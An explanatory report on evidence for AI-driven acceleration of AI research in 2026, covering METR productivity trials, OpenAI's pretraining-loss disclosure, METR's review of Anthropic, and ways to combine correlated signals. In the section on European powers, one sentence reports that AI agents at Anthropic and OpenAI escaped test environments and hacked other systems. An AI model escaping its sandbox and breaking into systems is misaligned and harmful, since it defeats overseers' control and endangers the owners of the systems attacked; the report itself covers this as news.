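Kwa mainly worries that a line of code may be worth less than before. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code they wouldn't have bothered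 to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks, or use AI because it is fun. Kwa still settled on about 2.5.

Anthropic had written that April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short" of a doubling. The two claims are compatible because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites one estimate that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. By that estimate, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would speed up research by only 1.77 times. To double the pace, each would have to get 3.5 times as much done.

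Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates in a March 2026 survey, with a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true gain of that size very unlikely, if it means that AI helps as much as doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast would.

### When AI slowed programmers down

There is good reason to doubt what programmers report about their own speed. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

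That result comes from tools that are now more than a year out of date, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for programmers today. The developers mostly used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before coding agents had become common. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what they believed and what happened is still a useful warning about surveys.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to get a newer figure. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026), which describes what went wrong with the trial, reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

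METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

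If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds two of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving on the other eight is just under 19%. Because people are most reluctant to give up AI where it helps most, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The problem will get worse as the tools improve.

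METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. METR thinks value is closer to what matters, since people use AI for quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

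Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample probably leans towards those with strong views. The survey is better evidence that "three times faster" overstates the benefit than of the benefit's size.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a figure that developers normally keep secret. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that typically gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

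OpenAI's data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, the probability a model typically assigns to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now rises by about 17%.

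The cause is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR should have considered a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human work, combined with a lot of unused computing power, could bend the curve in the same way without any help from AI. Knowing each model's training compute would help to distinguish between these explanations.

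Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss would therefore not show most of a gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

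The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

METR did its own analysis but relied on OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI trained the models, chose the text, ran the test and decided which results to publish. METR could recalculate the slope, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test without the base models and the private code. A mistake in the data, or a missing model, would also affect METR's sevenfold figure. So would the choice of text. If later models trained on more code written in OpenAI's style, they would predict this sample better without improving as much at everything else.

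None of this suggests that the figures are false. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that publication gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. But Pachocki wants companies to use loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance, and a company has more reason to distort a figure once a limit depends on it. A company could also respect the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks limits based on it would need other safeguards.

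An outside auditor could make the measurement much stronger by writing new text after the models have finished training and watching each company test its models on that text. The auditor would have to measure loss per character, because different companies' models divide text into tokens differently.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders in to check its claims, as Anthropic has done several times with METR. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. Much of the case depended on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

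METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field of research. The February report gave readers a correct conclusion with weak support, and they would have had trouble discovering the weakness because the report drew on internal tests, monitoring and survey responses that the public couldn't see. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

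The next case was closer to a dispute over wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold, the level its safety policy uses as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's best estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold in July.

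The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it gave a different impression from the private one, and only someone with both documents could have noticed the difference.

METR's largest investigation, of Anthropic, ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or three.

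The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Unreleased models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace of progress hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that reading.

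METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed at first, in late 2025.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic's speedup may have had the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor a year later. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

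Outsiders can't evaluate METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but couldn't describe the contents.

The consequences of METR's estimate are also uncertain. Cotra, who took no part in the investigation, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra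 estimates that about ten times is needed. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Their reports are weak support for the estimate because programmers judged their own speed so badly in 2025, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but Anthropic supplied free tokens and controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. The public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, but it is still far better evidence than Anthropic's alone, because people with no stake in the company's sales saw the internal data and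 were free to disagree.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Arrangements like these also depend on employees who will talk candidly to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

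The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. A written agreement that lists what staff may share with an evaluator, and protects those who follow it, would reduce that risk without giving outsiders access to everything.

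### Audited accounts

Revenue is the easiest company figure to make more reliable, because accountants already know how to check it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Figures like these often rely on "annualised" revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, its annualised revenue at the end is $36 billion, but it has taken in only about $24 billion.

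Anthropic's plan to sell shares should make its revenue figures much easier to trust, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts. The process can also bring out other information, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. But auditors check a company's finances, so they could confirm what it spent on computing without learning how good its unreleased models are.

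### Disclosure laws and European powers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would reveal more about research itself, including how researchers divide their time, how much computing goes to each purpose, and what share of research spending goes on computing and other capital rather than staff. Accountants could verify that share, though it might rise only because chips had become more expensive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish totals for the whole industry. This would work better with several companies, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's.

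Existing laws don't go that far. METR has summarised the main ones for lab staff, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give officials some view of unreleased models, but they are self-reports, and the law doesn't require a figure for how much AI speeds up research.

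The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported in December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

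Those cases may show how far the powers reach inside a company. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that Europeans can buy but might have little power over one that a company uses only to develop its next model. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted METR report. Congress wouldn't need a new law to do this.

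### Crash tests for models

Car safety offers a model for routine testing. Euro NCAP has published standardised crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get top marks, but a Volvo got them within months. Taking part is voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. The organisation has changed its tests many times and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

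In an AI version, developers would hand over a model at least a week before release. An independent body would run every benchmark in the announcement, once on a standard harness and once on the developer's own, and publish both scores. The body would need money from several sources, so that no company could close it by withdrawing. Governments and large firms could push developers to take part by refusing to buy untested models.

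This would end most of the confusion over harnesses and missing settings, and if the tester chose the list of tests, a company could no longer publish only its best results. It would do little to help measure the other quantities in this section. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer to check that it matches the one the manufacturer supplied, but nobody can buy an unreleased model, and no single test of a finished model can show how much AI helped to build it. An auditor would need continuing access to the company's internal models and research records, and a legal right to publish its findings that didn't depend on the company inviting it back.

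## Combining signals whose errors may be shared

Outsiders can learn more by combining measurements than by relying on one. Two measurements that agree are more convincing than one only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If three articles repeat a company's press release, a mistake in the release will appear in all three.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, and their random errors are equally large. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all n estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent ones:

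effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67 independent sources. Ten are worth 1.82, and a hundred 1.98. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that the sources don't share. If each source is typically off by 10 points, the average of five independent sources is typically off by about 4.5 points. With r = 0.5, it is off by about 7.7. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias, so if every source is 5 points too high, the average is too.

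*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

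Kohli could measure the correlation only because people had supplied reference answers. Without reference answers, we can't tell whether two evaluators who give a model nearly the same score are both accurate or share a large error.

Two tests can also have correlated results without sharing errors. If both accurately measure the same ability, they should rank models in much the same way, but the second test then adds little information. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the six benchmarks on a popular leaderboard for open models behaved like about 1.7 separate measures. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, so the leaderboard's average nearly counted one ability twice. The model with the best average ranked 441st on the leaderboard's mathematics test.

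### Seven systems and 1.85 sources

Costa set out to forecast AI capability from public data by relating training compute to METR's time horizon. Few systems had figures for both, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence up to August 12, 2026.

| Type of system | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
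| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The gaps are systematic. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. A forecaster can still fit a line to the seven systems with both figures, but that line would leave out the newest models and all the open ones. It also couldn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better methods or data.

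Of the 71 quantitative capability results in Costa's record, 52 (73.2%) came from a single METR programme, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use for markets. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share. Four equal sources would give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and one source that supplied everything would give 1. METR's share contributes 0.732², or 0.536, and the other 15 sources raise the total only to 0.542. Dividing 1 by the index gives 1.85, the number of equal sources that would be just as concentrated.

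That 1.85 measures something different from the effective number in Kohli's study, because the Herfindahl index counts who produced the results and doesn't use their errors. It would treat two organisations as separate even if both had copied the same data. METR's 52 results are still useful despite the concentration. If METR's tasks make every model's horizon look 30% too long, comparisons between models will still be right. The concentration matters more for a claim about the absolute level, or about a change in pace that METR's choice of tasks could have produced.

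Costa picked the 62 systems by hand to suit the planned analysis, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. A different selection could give quite different percentages. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published benchmark results, so a record with only 71 results omits most of what outsiders have measured. The shortage of compute figures for recent closed models is probably real, since developers rarely publish them. The 73.2% describes Costa's sample and isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field.

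The audit also found a problem with linking results from old and new versions of tests. METR had measured seven systems with both versions of its time horizon. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same percentage, a line fitted to the logarithms of the two sets of results would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so new results need adjusting before anyone adds them to an old trend.

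Seven systems are too few to estimate the adjustment precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. The slope also depends on the scale. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using percentages and 0.98 using log-odds, the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

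### Checking official growth figures from space

Economists have dealt with a similar problem, because governments measure their own economic growth and benefit from reporting a high figure. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

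An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), sets out the basic equation:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × autocracy + δ × autocracy × ln(lights) + country and year effects

Here β is the percentage rise in GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light in the freest countries, and δ is the extra rise in reported GDP as a country becomes more autocratic. The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of leaving street lamps on, and the year effects remove changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. If light and real growth are related in the same way everywhere, a positive δ suggests that autocracies exaggerate their growth.

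Martinez found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. When night-time light increases by an amount that goes with 2% growth in a democracy, an autocracy reports 2.7%. An earlier draft, based on fewer countries and years, put the overstatement at 15% to 30% for the most autocratic governments.

Martinez tested whether autocracies might really grow in ways that produce less light, for instance through heavy industry. Differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity did not explain the gap. Its timing also points to manipulation. The gap was larger in years of weak growth and before elections, and among poorer countries it appeared only after they had become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid. It also appeared only in investment and government spending, which governments estimate themselves, and not in exports and imports, which trading partners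 also record. A difference in how economies use light would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

However, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) found in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that the relationship between light and growth varies with the period, the satellite, and whether researchers compare counties or whole provinces. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP has grown. Gibson and his coauthors mainly criticize researchers who estimate the relationship in one setting and apply it in another. Martinez compared whole countries over the same years, which avoids some of this problem, but the 35% figure still depends on light and growth being related in autocracies much as they are in democracies.

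Light is a poor guide to one country's growth in one year, but the noise averages out over thousands of observations. The check also worked because governments don't control the satellites and real activity affects both light and reported growth. Martinez could also compare against democracies, whose figures were more trustworthy.

The AI signals most like night-time lights are physical and financial. A data centre needs cooling equipment whatever its owner announces, and a chip buyer's spending should match a supplier's audited revenue. Independent records of web use can also check claims about users, if the panel covers the right devices. Capability is harder to check this way, because the company that reports the score also trains the model and may train it for the test. Outsiders can learn how much a company usually overstates its released models' scores, but this is a poor guide to models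 that nobody else can test, because the company may be less careful with those scores.

### Did AI progress accelerate?

AI progress may have accelerated in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and again in 2026. Evidence for one acceleration doesn't confirm the other.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the early results, measured how well that curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a tougher test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve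 can match past results closely and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, while the fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the test can't determine how fast progress is now.

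The table lists these results alongside the later signals. The last column describes what a company would have to do to change each one without a matching improvement in its AI.

| Signal | Change in pace | Whose data | What could bias it | What it would take to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Faster from 2024 | Epoch AI's tests and published scores | Newer tests may favour reasoning models | Training for many tests at once |
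| Time horizon | Faster from 2024 | METR's tests | Short and long tasks may behave differently | Training on similar software tasks |
| Mathematics index | Faster from 2024 | Epoch AI and the MathArena test site | Few older tests | Training on similar problems |
| WeirdML index | Steady | WeirdML's test results | Only about a year of early data | Training for one test |
| Software flaws found | Much faster in 2026 | Public security records | Larger searches | Paying for more searching |
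| Famous open problems solved | Much faster in 2026 | Published proofs | Extra effort on famous problems | Paying for more attempts, or releasing a backlog at once |
| Speed records for programs | No clear change by August 2026 | Public contests and software makers | Unpublished improvements | Keeping improvements secret |
| Pretraining loss | Faster from February 2026 | OpenAI | Choice of text and models | Publishing a different selection |
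| AI companies' revenue | Faster in 2025 and early 2026 | Company reports | Changing mix of companies | Selling at a loss, or falsifying accounts |
| Price of renting AI chips | Up about 30% in four months by spring 2026 | Rental market | Chip shortages | Renting enough chips to move the market |

A company can choose a flattering sample of text for a loss curve at almost no cost. Raising the number of discoveries costs more. If each of the roughly 4,000 attempts behind OpenAI's October mathematics release cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million. The results were real, but a company could spend ten times as much in one month and make its AI appear to improve suddenly. Spending can also raise the number of software flaws found. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview for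 finding and fixing them.

Revenue is the most expensive signal to inflate, and Todd calls it the hardest to game. A company that added $3 billion in sales by selling $2 worth of computing for every $1 would lose $3 billion. Even so, total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster. Suppose one company has $1 billion in revenue and grows tenfold each year, while another has $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd thinks this explains much of the apparent acceleration, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

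### Which agreements are independent

The three measures that sped up in 2024 provide less evidence of an acceleration than three independent measures would, because they all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. The ECI also uses some of the same mathematics tests as the mathematics index. If the three measures' errors had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it), together they would provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent measures.

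*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests how the tests could have created the acceleration. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. Many of the newer benchmarks also focus on the multi-step reasoning that the new models were built for. The ECI's formula allows for different slopes but assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's time horizon also combines different sets of tests. About the easiest quarter of its tasks come from one collection and most of the rest from another, and progress appears to speed up roughly where the first collection becomes too easy for models.

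By this account, WeirdML showed no acceleration because it is a single test with no join. But Epoch AI offers two other explanations, that companies haven't focused their training on tasks like WeirdML's and that a year of early data may be too little to reveal a change. The essay calls its own evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models were also a real change in how companies trained AI, which was a good reason to expect faster progress on these tests.

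Researchers could test these explanations with models that already exist. Running more old open-weight models on WeirdML would fill in the missing early data. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks that cover models from both before and after 2024 would show whether the acceleration depends on the newer tests. If the acceleration remained, the essay's explanation would become much less likely. Until then, progress on mathematics and coding tests probably sped up in 2024, but it is uncertain by how much. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the pace increased by 90% on the ECI and 40% on the time horizon, with the two increases beginning six months apart.

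For 2026, the new time horizons, the study of discoveries, the analysis of OpenAI's loss curve and the investigation of Anthropic all came from METR, but their data came from METR's own tests, public records and two different companies. A recurring mistake in METR's analysis could affect all four, while a faulty METR task would directly affect only the time horizons. Tracing where the numbers came from is therefore more useful than checking who published the result.

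It is also easy to count one source as two. In spring 2026 Todd compared two charts of Claude Mythos's progress, one on Epoch AI's scale and one on Anthropic's. The first put Mythos on the existing trend, and the second showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both used Anthropic's data, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale for the first chart. Even if both charts had shown an acceleration, they would not have been independent evidence of it.

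Of the independent signals for 2026, the solved mathematics problems and the rise in software flaws agree most strongly. Different people keep the two records, and neither depends on a benchmark's scale. Some spending decisions by AI companies could affect both, but Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months by spending more on models that weren't capable of it. Chip rental prices come from a separate market, but they are weak evidence because a shortage could raise them just as easily as better AI could.

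### Reading a disagreement

The discovery of software flaws and progress in mathematics sped up, but the pace of new speed records for programs didn't. Averaging the three would suggest a moderate acceleration and hide this difference, which could come from uneven spending, secrecy, incomplete data or the abilities of AI.

These explanations can be checked separately. If spending is the reason, a fixed budget should produce similar progress in each field. If secrecy is the reason, companies should report efficiency gains that never appear in the public records, and they do. METR quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make improvements that raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%. Flat public records are therefore weak evidence about progress inside the labs, though OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that such gains are coming faster than before. Such records are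 better evidence about public software such as the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish every change.

When two sources disagree about the same quantity, it helps to look at which one a company could have influenced more easily. If a company's loss curve bends sharply but nothing unusual appears among its customers, in outside tests or in discoveries, the choice of text used to calculate the loss deserves a closer look. If the other signals move later, the loss curve may have shown the change first. Always trusting the signal that is hardest to fake, such as revenue, would mean reacting slowly, because revenue depends on sales teams, prices and chip supply as well as on what the models can do.

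The combined evidence indicates that AI's contributions to mathematics and to finding software flaws accelerated sharply in 2026. The evidence for a general acceleration across all kinds of work is much weaker, because nearly every signal that sped up involves answers a computer can check.

### A minimal design for a redundant system

A better system could start with a fixed panel of about 30 open-weight models, ranging from weak to strong. Evaluators would store copies of the weights and run the models on their own machines. Whenever a test or harness changed, they would run the whole panel on both versions. The models wouldn't have changed, so any shift in scores beyond chance would have to come from the test or its setup. Thirty is near the top of Costa's estimate of how many shared systems it takes to detect a 10% change in slope. Because the best open models are some months behind the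 best closed ones, evaluators would also need to test a few closed models on both versions before their makers withdrew them.

At least two organisations should test some of the same models, using separately written tasks and their own harnesses. If one tests only American models and the other only Chinese ones, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the evaluators. Each should also run a sample of the other's tasks. If organisation A gets the same score as B on B's tasks but a very different score on its own, the tasks are the likely cause. If the scores already differ on B's tasks, the harness or the model version is a more likely cause. The organisations should have different main funders, and each should include some work that only people can judge, so that they don't all leave it unmeasured.

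Every published result should come with the exact model version, the harness and its tools, the reasoning effort, the token limit, the number of attempts and the cost. Evaluators should also publish failed and abandoned runs. They could keep the questions private and still release all of this.

Finally, they should decide what would count as an acceleration before they see the results. Costa likewise recommends freezing the rules for testing a forecast in advance. For example, if two capability indexes have each been rising by 14 points a year, the evaluators could agree in January to announce an acceleration only if both rise by at least 21 points by December. If just one does, they would report that the evidence is mixed and investigate the difference. Suppose each index has a 10% chance of passing that threshold by luck. The chance that both do is 1% if their errors are independent, but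 10% if their errors are identical. The evaluators should therefore publish the rule along with a list of the tests, data and funders the two indexes share.
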